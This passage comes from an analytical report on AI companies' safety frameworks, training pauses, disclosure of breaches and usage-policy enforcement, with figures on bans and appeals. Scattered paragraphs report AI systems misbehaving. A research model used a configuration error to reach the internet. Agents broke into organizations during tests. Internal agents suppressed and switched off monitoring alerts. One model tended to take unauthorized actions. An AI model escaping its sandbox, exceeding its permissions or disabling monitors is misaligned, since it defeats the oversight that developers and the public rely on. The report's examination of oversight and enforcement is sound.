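| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks, announced November 30 | No |

#### Astra at the Critical level

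On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

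OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt until it has specified safeguards once a model reaches the Critical level. It does not cover a case in which the company merely cannot rule out that level. OpenAI's partial pause in August therefore went beyond what the framework explicitly required, but it was not a full halt because work that met the new requirements continued.

On September 1 OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, which settled that the duty applied. It began releasing the model two days later. Whether it kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying the safeguards. The August announcement lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the model's weights, and additional monitoring. If this list and the work that followed amount to a Critical standard, OpenAI met the condition before it confirmed the level and needed no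 further halt. If the standard has to be part of the framework, OpenAI released a Critical model without one. The framework leaves OpenAI to decide this, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

#### The pauses in training

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it had also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored this work gradually as the environments became more secure.

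This pause extended beyond models at Critical, the only ones covered by the duty to halt. OpenAI said it wanted time to meet its own standards, "so we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Sam Altman linked the pause to a commitment to step in when capabilities begin to outpace safety work, EdexLive reported in *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. That commitment is broader and vaguer than anything the framework requires, so most of the August pause was voluntary, though OpenAI had strong reasons for it after the attack on Hugging Face.

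In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Infocom, drawing on TechCrunch, connects the pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task and users' images leaked.

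This time the framework probably did require a pause, at least for any model at Critical. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of such a model during development. A model getting onto the internet through a configuration error is good evidence that the safeguards are insufficient, so continuing unchanged would have been hard to reconcile with that promise. Yet OpenAI later presented the pause as a costly choice. It may have been partly required and partly a choice, because it also covered training for models below Critical.

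OpenAI resumed training in October. It had written on September 28 that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it presented this as a belief and its guidelines as early ones, so it could restart training without such documents and not break a promise. In November it described firmer controls, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Under these controls, a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, a figure that an auditor could test.

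#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI stopped the planned release of Astra's successor after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour.

The framework has no threshold for misalignment, so a model's tendency to exceed instructions does not by itself create an obligation for OpenAI. The tendency becomes relevant if the model is also rated High or Critical in another area, as a successor to Astra very likely would be in cybersecurity. If OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards insufficient, the framework required the company to hold the model back. If leadership found them adequate and still decided against a release, OpenAI was more careful than the framework required. OpenAI has not published the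 finding that would show which happened.

#### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted more time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also held back the general release of some models and restricted the internal use of one.

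Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, because its duties to delay begin only at the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 5.5 below that threshold in September. Amodei described the delay as holding the company to a higher standard. Anthropic had said it remained free to take such steps after it dropped its commitment to pause.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay, as "more than a month", in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on October 26. As the post concedes, the prospectus makes the claim more credible because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But it doesn't confirm the length of the delay or show what the company would have done without the delay.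 Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin pretraining. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, but he has not published a test for what counts as satisfactory.

### Which breaches outsiders get to see

These cases are not a fair sample of the promises companies keep or break. Anyone who looks for a model card can see that it is missing, but a skipped evaluation or a weak password becomes known only if the company, an auditor or an employee reports it. If a company broke ten promises about publishing and ten about testing, and outsiders discovered nine of the former and one of the latter, publishing failures would make up 90 percent of the known cases but only half of the actual total.

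The incidents of 2026 show that safety failures can go undisclosed or unnoticed. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says the 80 losses of control are more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The figure is OpenAI's own count, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, and the public learned it only because a state investigator asked. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into three organizations when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, and a company that had not done such a review would have had nothing to report.

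Counting known breaches makes companies that look for and report them appear worse than companies that don't. Four of Anthropic's lapses from 2024 are known because it published them. A company that has never reported a lapse may have followed its framework perfectly or may never have checked.

Sometimes the company itself may not know whether it kept to its framework. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If that happens, a company with a duty to report incidents may miss those that left no record.

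Employees are the people most likely to reveal breaches that a company knows about and keeps quiet. In February 2026, Anthropic widened its channels for reporting violations of its policy and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If a court finds the allegation true, it would mean that OpenAI's public record is less complete as a result.

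Auditors could find breaches without waiting for someone to come forward, but Gallagher doubts that audits are enough. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for California's law, because in Gallagher's view Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. Gallagher would rather have an independent body write the standards, as happens in accounting. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued against fixing technical standards in law while the technology changes so quickly, and thinks SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength.

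Gallagher's objection is strongest for vague promises. Several of the disputed promises, though written by the companies, were precise enough for an auditor to check. Someone with access to Google's files could find out in a day whether it tested the new Deep Think before release. An auditor at OpenAI could find out how widely staff used GPT-5.3-Codex and which safeguards were running at the time.

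## What companies report about bans and appeals

The company that writes a usage policy also detects violations, chooses sanctions and hears appeals, so the public learns about enforcement mostly from the company's own counts. Anthropic (2025) began publishing its counts in February 2025 on its Transparency Hub website. Every six months it reports the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received and bans it reversed on appeal. It also reports the number of reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and requests for data it received from governments.

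### From detection to appeal

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), written to comply with the EU's law on online platforms, describes how the company detects violations. Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside a conversation, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of violation. To detect child abuse material, it also compares a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image with databases of known images. Users can also report violations in the parts of the service that the EU law covers.

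Anthropic's help page lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Anthropic also sends warnings. For businesses that use Claude through the API, these depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, so a firm that makes millions of requests may not be warned about a single violation.

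The word "repeated" suggests that customers will not normally lose an account over one violation, but the Usage Policy lets Anthropic end access after one violation, or on suspicion. Users have complained of bans without warning. IT之家's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, a Chinese article on Anthropic's figures, mentions someone who lost an account 15 minutes after opening it, before sending a message. If the story is accurate, the ban was probably based on the user's location or sign-up details.

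To appeal a ban, a customer logs in with the banned account and fills out a form. Anthropic's Safeguards team then reviews the ban. The same team designs the detection systems, so it is partly judging its own work. Customers whose organization is on hold can request a review by clicking a button, but those who dispute a warning must send an email. Banned customers can delete their accounts and export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

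The help page sets no deadline for a reply and says that replies are slower than normal. Some users in IT之家's article complained that they found no form after logging in, or that the refusal cited no specific rule. Nobody has independently confirmed these complaints, and Anthropic's figures don't include how long appeals take or what reasons customers receive.

### Two years of figures

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
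|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic publishes the three counts, and the percentages follow from them. Because the counts are rounded, the last digit of each percentage is approximate.

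Anthropic reported that bans fell by more than a third between late 2024 and early 2025, then doubled by the end of 2025. Overturns stayed between 1,000 and 1,700 in each of these three periods. In the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic, bans rose nearly eightfold from the previous half-year. Appeals rose at almost the same rate, to about 2,200 a day, while overturns rose about 25-fold.

### How many bans were mistakes?

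Anthropic's 2026 appeal figures don't show whether its appeals process is fair or how many of its bans were mistakes. IT之家 concluded that appeals are almost useless because about nine in ten failed, but a perfectly fair system would produce the same result if nine in ten of the people appealing had broken the rules. The 10.6 percent success rate for appeals can't be applied to all bans, because about 96.5 percent of bans drew no appeal (more, if some customers appealed more than once), and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of those were justified.

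The estimated share of bans that were wrongful depends heavily on how often wrongly banned people appeal. The table shows three possibilities for the first half of 2026, assuming that each appeal concerned a different account and that the reviewers were always right.

| If this share of wrongly banned customers appealed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 42,000 | 0.37% |
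| One in five | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 3.5%, the same as everyone else | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

Overturns per appeal therefore equal the share of wrongful bans only in the last case, when innocent and guilty customers are equally likely to appeal. That seems unlikely. A programmer who has lost months of work has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer with 50 other accounts does not. But someone who had tried Claude only once might not bother to appeal even an obvious mistake.

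The reviewers can also be wrong. The true number of mistaken bans is higher than the table suggests if they reject valid appeals, and lower if they restore some accounts out of leniency. Some of the overturns may also concern bans from the previous half-year, because a user banned in late December can appeal in January and get a decision in February.

The rise from 3.3 to 10.6 percent has at least three possible explanations: the detection systems made more mistakes, the reviewers became more generous, or a larger share of the appeals came from people with a good case. Overturns per ban also tripled, which suggests that mistakes became more common, but more careful review of appeals would produce the same numbers.

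### Why bans rose nearly eightfold

The obvious explanation for the rise in bans is growth. Anthropic does not publish its number of accounts alongside its bans, so revenue is a rough substitute. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, $4.59 billion for the whole year and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue rose about 4.7-fold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If bans had risen at the same rate, Anthropic would have banned about 6.9 million accounts, so growth would not explain the other 4.5 million or so.

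How closely bans track revenue depends on the starting point. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, revenue rose 14-fold and bans about 16.5-fold. But revenue in the first half of 2025 was three times that of all of 2024, and bans fell. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of accounts, because free accounts bring in none and large businesses bring in a lot. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at $789 million from subscriptions and about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by use. Growth probably explains much of the rise in bans, but it isn't possible to tell how much from these figures.

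Automated sign-ups could produce millions of bans quickly, but Anthropic has not published a count of them. The appeals also give some reason to doubt that automated sign-ups explain the whole rise in bans. If the 10 million additional bans had all fallen on throwaway accounts whose owners never appealed, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5 percent of bans. Instead, the number of appeals rose with the number of bans, and the appeal rate stayed at 3.5 percent. Either many of the additional bans affected people who wanted their accounts back, or the operators of fake accounts also appeal in large numbers.

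The known cases of mass fraud are too small to settle the matter. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude*. Even if Anthropic banned all of those accounts within the half-year, they would make up only 0.2 percent of the accounts it banned in that period.

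Resale has somewhat better support as a cause. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian trade-press report, lists unauthorized resale of Claude access among the violations behind the revenue Anthropic has disclosed from rule-breaking customers. Anthropic has also told investors that users it cuts off may return through replacement accounts. If it bans one reseller under ten names, its ban count rises by ten. But the numbers of resellers and replacement accounts are not public.

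The total includes regional blocks, which Anthropic names as a reason for bans. Anthropic tightened its regional rules in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from places such as China were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. The new rule covers any organization more than 50 percent owned by companies from an unsupported region, according to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. The article adds that some individuals in China reach American chatbots through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

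The timing fits less well, because the ownership rule came early in a half-year with only 1.45 million bans. The rule would explain the jump only if Anthropic began enforcing it strictly several months later. In May 2026, Інше ТВ's *Claude почав масово блокувати акаунти росіян* (2026) relayed Russian reports of several hundred blocked users, on which Anthropic had not commented. Even a thousand such users would be less than 0.01 percent of the total. The mass blocking of Russian accounts that Sostav describes took place in October, so it will appear in the figures for the second half of the year.

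Anthropic may also have changed which bans it counts. In August 2025, its page on bans mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. By the update of January 29, 2026, the same paragraph also named the consumer and commercial terms of service and the Supported Region Policy. Anthropic may only have described its existing practice more fully, but if the earlier totals left out location-based bans, they are not comparable with the later ones. The broader wording already accompanied the figure of 1.45 million, so the change cannot by itself explain the rise that followed.

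The evidence therefore supports growth as a partial cause, and resale and regional blocks as causes whose effects haven't been measured. There is only a plausible argument that automated sign-ups contributed. A breakdown of bans by reason would resolve most of this uncertainty. Anthropic must already record a reason for many bans, since its help page says that a customer's right to export data depends on the violation on the account.

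### Child-safety reports and European reports

Child-safety figures are more specific than ban figures because they cover one kind of violation. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it counts reports instead and lists 15,079. One report can contain several pieces of content, so the last figure may understate the increase.

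In the 2026 figures, 12,614 reports came from matching against known images, 2,018 came from a newer classifier that looks for images not yet in any database, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. These add up to 14,825, 254 short of the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. Before the classifier, Anthropic's published account of its methods mentioned only matching against known images, so some of the increase since 2024 probably comes from better detection. The figures don't show whether abuse itself became more common.

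Child-safety cases would make up only about 0.13 percent of the 11.4 million bans even if every report had led to the ban of a different account. That share is too small to justify the prominence IT之家 gives child-safety enforcement in its explanation.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a different kind of report. Anthropic's first covers May to December 2025 and only some features of Claude.ai, its chatbot service. It describes enforcement actions and how complaints are handled. The counts are in a separate spreadsheet that follows the EU's standard template. A shared template should eventually make companies easier to compare, although Anthropic says the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The reporting period doesn't match the half-years Anthropic uses for its worldwide figures, so a reader can't subtract the European figures from those to see how Europe differs.

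Anthropic's figures don't show whether OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI enforce their rules more or less strictly, or disclose more or less about enforcement. Companies may count banned accounts, pieces of removed content or reports to NCMEC, and only figures in the same unit can be compared. Company-wide child-safety totals for Google, Microsoft and Meta would also mix AI misuse with ordinary uploads and posts, because Google runs YouTube, Microsoft runs Bing, and Meta runs Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's total would be more comparable to Anthropic's, but a company with many more users, or one whose models make images, should expect more reports even if its customers behave no worse.

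### What companies disclose about their methods

According to Klyman's summary of the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, all ten developers in the index disclosed which uses they permitted, restricted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules. Only two gave users a justification when they enforced the policy against them.

These results are three years old and predate Anthropic's first counts, so they are best read as a starting point. The indicators are also less demanding than they may seem. A company could satisfy the one on enforcement by describing its filters and sanctions, without publishing any numbers. The indicator on justification matters more to customers, because they can hardly write a useful appeal without knowing which rule they are accused of breaking.

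Governments have asked companies to do little to enforce their usage policies. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but not to enforce those policies. Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House do not require enforcement either. China's rules of July 2023 do require providers to act against illegal use, by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service.

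### The enforcement rate and its missing denominator

A company's enforcement rate is the share of usage policy violations that lead to a sanction. A count of bans alone can mislead because it leaves out the total number of violations. For example, a company that punishes 100,000 of a million violations has an enforcement rate of 10 percent, while one that punishes 90,000 of 100,000 has a rate of 90 percent despite punishing fewer.

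Anthropic does not publish the figures needed to calculate what share of policy violations lead to enforcement. The total number of violations is unknown because nobody counts the ones that go undetected, and Anthropic does not publish the number it detects. The number of bans is not a reliable count of violations that led to enforcement, because it includes mistaken bans and leaves out warnings and temporary limits.

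Ban figures also don't measure how many violations each account committed. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that between May and July 2026 Anthropic detected over 151 million exchanges from about 3,500 fraudulent accounts that were copying Claude's abilities, an average of about 43,000 each. Each of these accounts would count as one ban, the same as an account that Anthropic closed before it was used.

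Business customers also make Anthropic's ban count harder to interpret, because thousands of people may use Claude through one firm's account. If the firm blocks an abusive user itself, that user may never appear in Anthropic's figures. When Anthropic bans such a firm, the count rises by one although thousands lose access. Anthropic does not separate businesses from private users in its count. It also does not state whether the count includes customers who buy Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which handled 47 percent of its sales in 2025, according to Business Standard.

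Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering gives a figure that is closer to a rate, though it is a share of revenue. Customers who broke the rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of the $33.242 billion total reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

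The 5 to 7 percent is a share of revenue, so it doesn't show what share of customers or requests broke the rules. A few large resellers could account for most of that revenue, and a free account used to harass someone adds nothing to it. The estimate covers only customers Anthropic identified as breaching its commercial terms or usage policies. Anthropic expects to revise it as better monitoring uncovers activity it had missed, so the estimate could rise because enforcement improved.

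The disclosure also reveals a conflict of interest. Anthropic earns money from customers who break the rules until it cuts them off, and it warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. Even so, it expanded detection and restrictions in August and September, and it expects the share of revenue from these accounts to shrink. Bans may therefore rise again in the next half-yearly report even if customers' behavior doesn't change.

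A company could estimate its own enforcement rate by sampling. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and found 50 clear violations, 30 of which the company had already acted on. The estimated rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 46 to 74 percent. Readers would learn much more from this estimate than from a count of bans, but reviewers would have to read private conversations to produce it. Sampling would also work only for common violations. If customers sought help with a biological weapon in one conversation out of ten million, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of including even one such request, so the company would have to find those cases another way.

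## Enforcement cases, from banned accounts to a dispute with a government

Ban totals don't show who the banned customers were or what they had done. Companies give some of this information in threat reports, which describe cases of misuse they found and how they responded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published several in 2025 and 2026. Other cases became public through consumer groups, journalists and courts, and some of these reflect less well on the companies.

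### What the threat reports cover

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes 10 cases, including online scams, hacking, job applications under false identities, and covert influence operations (propaganda campaigns that hide who is behind them). According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), the work took three months and four of the 10 cases probably originated in China.

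OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists seven operations. Four were covert influence operations and two were scams. In the seventh, users who were probably in China collected information about people in the United States and drafted emails that looked like attempts to deceive them.

Anthropic published its latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, on September 10, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, including surveillance, fraud and weapons development. The customers it describes include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and people with political motives.

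Google's reports concentrate on attackers' techniques. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) warned that attackers had begun to use malicious software that uses AI to change its own behaviour while it runs. The May 2026 edition draws partly on Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which helps organizations after a break-in. Google can therefore learn about some attacks from the victims, even if the attackers never used Google's models.

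These cases are good evidence that companies sometimes enforce their rules, and they show how, but not how often, because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Likewise, OpenAI's investigators may look harder at China or find cases there more newsworthy, so the four Chinese cases in its report don't mean that 40 percent of misuse comes from China.

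The largest published set of cases has a similar limit. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. But it included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so attackers who did something simple and left few traces were less likely to be in the sample. The 832 accounts also amount to less than 0.06 percent of the number Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone.

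### Who noticed first

According to its *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic finds cases through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. It credits automated safeguards and its own investigators with finding the 832 cyber accounts. That suggests the company usually noticed first, but an investigation can begin with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) credits the company's own tools with helping to detect two operations that appeared to come from China.

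These reports don't show how often an outsider noticed the misuse first. In its case studies of scams, for example, OpenAI starts with the ban and then describes the scammers' methods, but doesn't explain what first drew attention to the accounts. In one case, scammers posed as law firms that could recover money lost in earlier scams. OpenAI mentions that the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public alerts. The FBI alert it links to appears to date from August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI may have banned the accounts in response to that alert or before the FBI issued it.

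Anthropic's main espionage case raises the same question. Its investigators linked a Russian-speaking customer to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group already described in public reports. Microsoft had also described one of the customer's methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its own account. Anthropic doesn't say whether it identified the customer before or after reading Microsoft's work.

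If companies published the dates of the first violation, the first warning and the ban, along with the source of the warning, readers could tell how long the misuse lasted and who ended it. Companies might have to withhold some sources to protect informants, but they could still publish totals.

### What the bans achieved

The standard response is to ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share information with authorities and other companies. Its effect depends on its timing. The Russian-speaking customer in the espionage case targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and obtained more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. So when Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" an operation, it may have stopped the customer after serious harm had occurred.

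A determined customer can also carry on without the company's model. In one case, OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and some use of Chinese AI models. OpenAI banned the user's account, which can only have been a small setback for an operation of that size.

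Bans probably do more damage to customers who have built the model into their business. Scammers running a dating scheme, probably based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT accounts and the API to write adverts, translate messages and run an automated receptionist. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. The scammers' records suggested hundreds of victims a month, but OpenAI could not verify this and doesn't report whether the scam continued with another company's model.

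Not every serious case involved experienced criminals. Anthropic found a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who had targeted about 50 organizations, and identified two of the hackers as undergraduates. Anthropic cites such cases as evidence that AI has made sophisticated attacks possible for people with little skill. The cases partly support this, but Anthropic sees only customers using AI, so it can't compare them with attackers who did the same things without it.

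### An app builder: the FoloToy bear

The toy bear Kumma is an example of enforcement against a business that builds on an AI company's model. FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the bear's default model. In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had told testers how to find and light matches and had discussed sex in detail. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

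The public evidence suggests that outsiders noticed the problem first. OpenAI has not described any earlier action against FoloToy, and its spokesperson explained the suspension only after PIRG published. The company told Gizmodo that its policies forbid using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" anyone under 18. A family that bought the bear would have had no contract with OpenAI under which to complain, so the researchers did the checking for violations that the policy leaves to OpenAI.

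FoloToy also took its toys off sale, then brought them back about a week after OpenAI's statement, saying it had audited safety across the company and strengthened its filters. Its website again described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o", which Gizmodo took as a sign that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* said OpenAI was "seemingly" letting FoloToy use its models again. Futurism reported that neither company had answered its questions and that it was unclear whether FoloToy had regained access.

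eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* gives a different account, also based on FoloToy's website, in which the bear ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both descriptions could have been correct at different times. OpenAI probably restored access at some point, but the website is weak evidence because FoloToy might have left old text online.

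If OpenAI restored access, the suspension may have worked as intended, by making FoloToy fix a dangerous product. If FoloToy changed suppliers, OpenAI enforced its policy without necessarily making children safer. Either way, OpenAI did not publish what FoloToy had to change, and parents had only the toymaker's word that the bear was now safe.

### Competitors that copy a model

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. In the larger campaign of May to July, the average was about 43,000 exchanges per account. If the counts are comparable, the later operators used fewer accounts much more heavily, so the number of bans would have fallen while the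 copying increased.

Anthropic based its accusations on technical evidence such as internet addresses and details of the requests, most of which outsiders cannot check. It also had a commercial interest, since the accused companies sell competing models, though that doesn't make the accusations false. The volume and pattern of requests could be enough to tell systematic copying from ordinary use, but identifying the companies depends on Anthropic having traced the accounts correctly, which it has not had to prove in court.

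Google (2026) also described frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities, and it disabled accounts involved in malicious activity. So the practice is not confined to three companies or one country. Anthropic's September report lists distillation as one of seven kinds of harm, and the only misuse of Anthropic's strongest models in that report was distillation.

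### Stolen access and wrongly banned customers

Some people break the rules using stolen API keys instead of opening their own accounts. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use the model, with the usage billed to the customer. According to Anthropic, thieves find keys that customers accidentally left in public code or apps, then use them or sell them to unauthorized resellers. One group of hackers used a stolen key for about three weeks, and an activist who targeted political parties in Europe ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

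In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of such a group, a network it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. It alleges that they used leaked customer credentials to get into its AI services, altered what the services could do, and sold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A lawsuit can reach the people behind the scheme, whereas closing the account may hurt only the customer whose credentials they used.

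That customer may also look guilty. The activist's software mixed its requests with the rightful owner's, and Anthropic warns that the company will attribute the activity to the owner. If a small accounting firm's key appeared in a public file and a thief used it for an attack, the firm could lose its access to Claude even though it had broken no rule, except perhaps the one on keeping its key safe. It would then have to prove in an appeal that somebody else had sent the requests.

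Customers who say they were wrongly banned, such as the Chinese and Russian users who complained about Anthropic, rarely get a public answer. Companies have some reason to stay silent, because explaining a ban could reveal private conversations or help others avoid detection. Anthropic's clearest reply is its count of overturned bans, which shows that at least some complaints are justified but not which ones.

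Threat reports don't correct this imbalance, because they present the company's findings, usually without a reply from the customer. The missing reply matters little when investigators find a scammer's own profit records, but it matters more when the company infers who a customer is or what they intend. For example, a researcher testing security with permission may send many of the same requests as a criminal.

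### Tumbler Ridge and referrals to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it because, according to OpenAI, the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to harm others. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack.

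OpenAI then relaxed its rules on referrals. A user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time before the company can treat the risk as serious enough to report. OpenAI said it would have referred the account under the new rules. It also set up direct contact with the Canadian police. After discovering that the attacker had opened a second account, it promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

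Unlike in the other enforcement failures, OpenAI detected the violation in this case and applied its strongest sanction. But a ban protects the company's service and doesn't protect the people a user might attack. It can also make a warning less likely, since the company may stop seeing what the user writes.

The main objection to a looser rule is that it would refer many people who are not dangerous to the police. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 accounts with violent conversations, and five of the users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, it might refer 20 users, including one future attacker. Under a looser one, it might refer 1,000, including four. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop three more attacks, but the company also refers 996 people who would not have attacked anyone, compared with 19 under the strict rule.

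Some of those people will be writers, and others will have turned to a chatbot because they were afraid of their own thoughts. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop asking for help. When the company has already decided to ban an account, the new rule is still easier to defend than the old one, because the company has judged the conduct serious and should at least ask whether anyone else is in danger. Whether OpenAI has set the right threshold for referral depends on how many referrals it makes and how many the police find justified.

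The case also shows the limits of threat reports. OpenAI's report from the same month covers only scams, influence operations and the targeting of people in the United States, so it gives no information about how the company handles customers who may be planning violence.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In all these cases, a company acted against a customer or could have done so. The reverse happened in 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, acted against Anthropic after the company refused to drop two restrictions for it.

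#### The two restrictions

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

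Anthropic argued that Claude was not ready for safe use in either area, a position described at the start of the court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The weapons restriction covered only fully autonomous weapons, so it did not rule out every military use.

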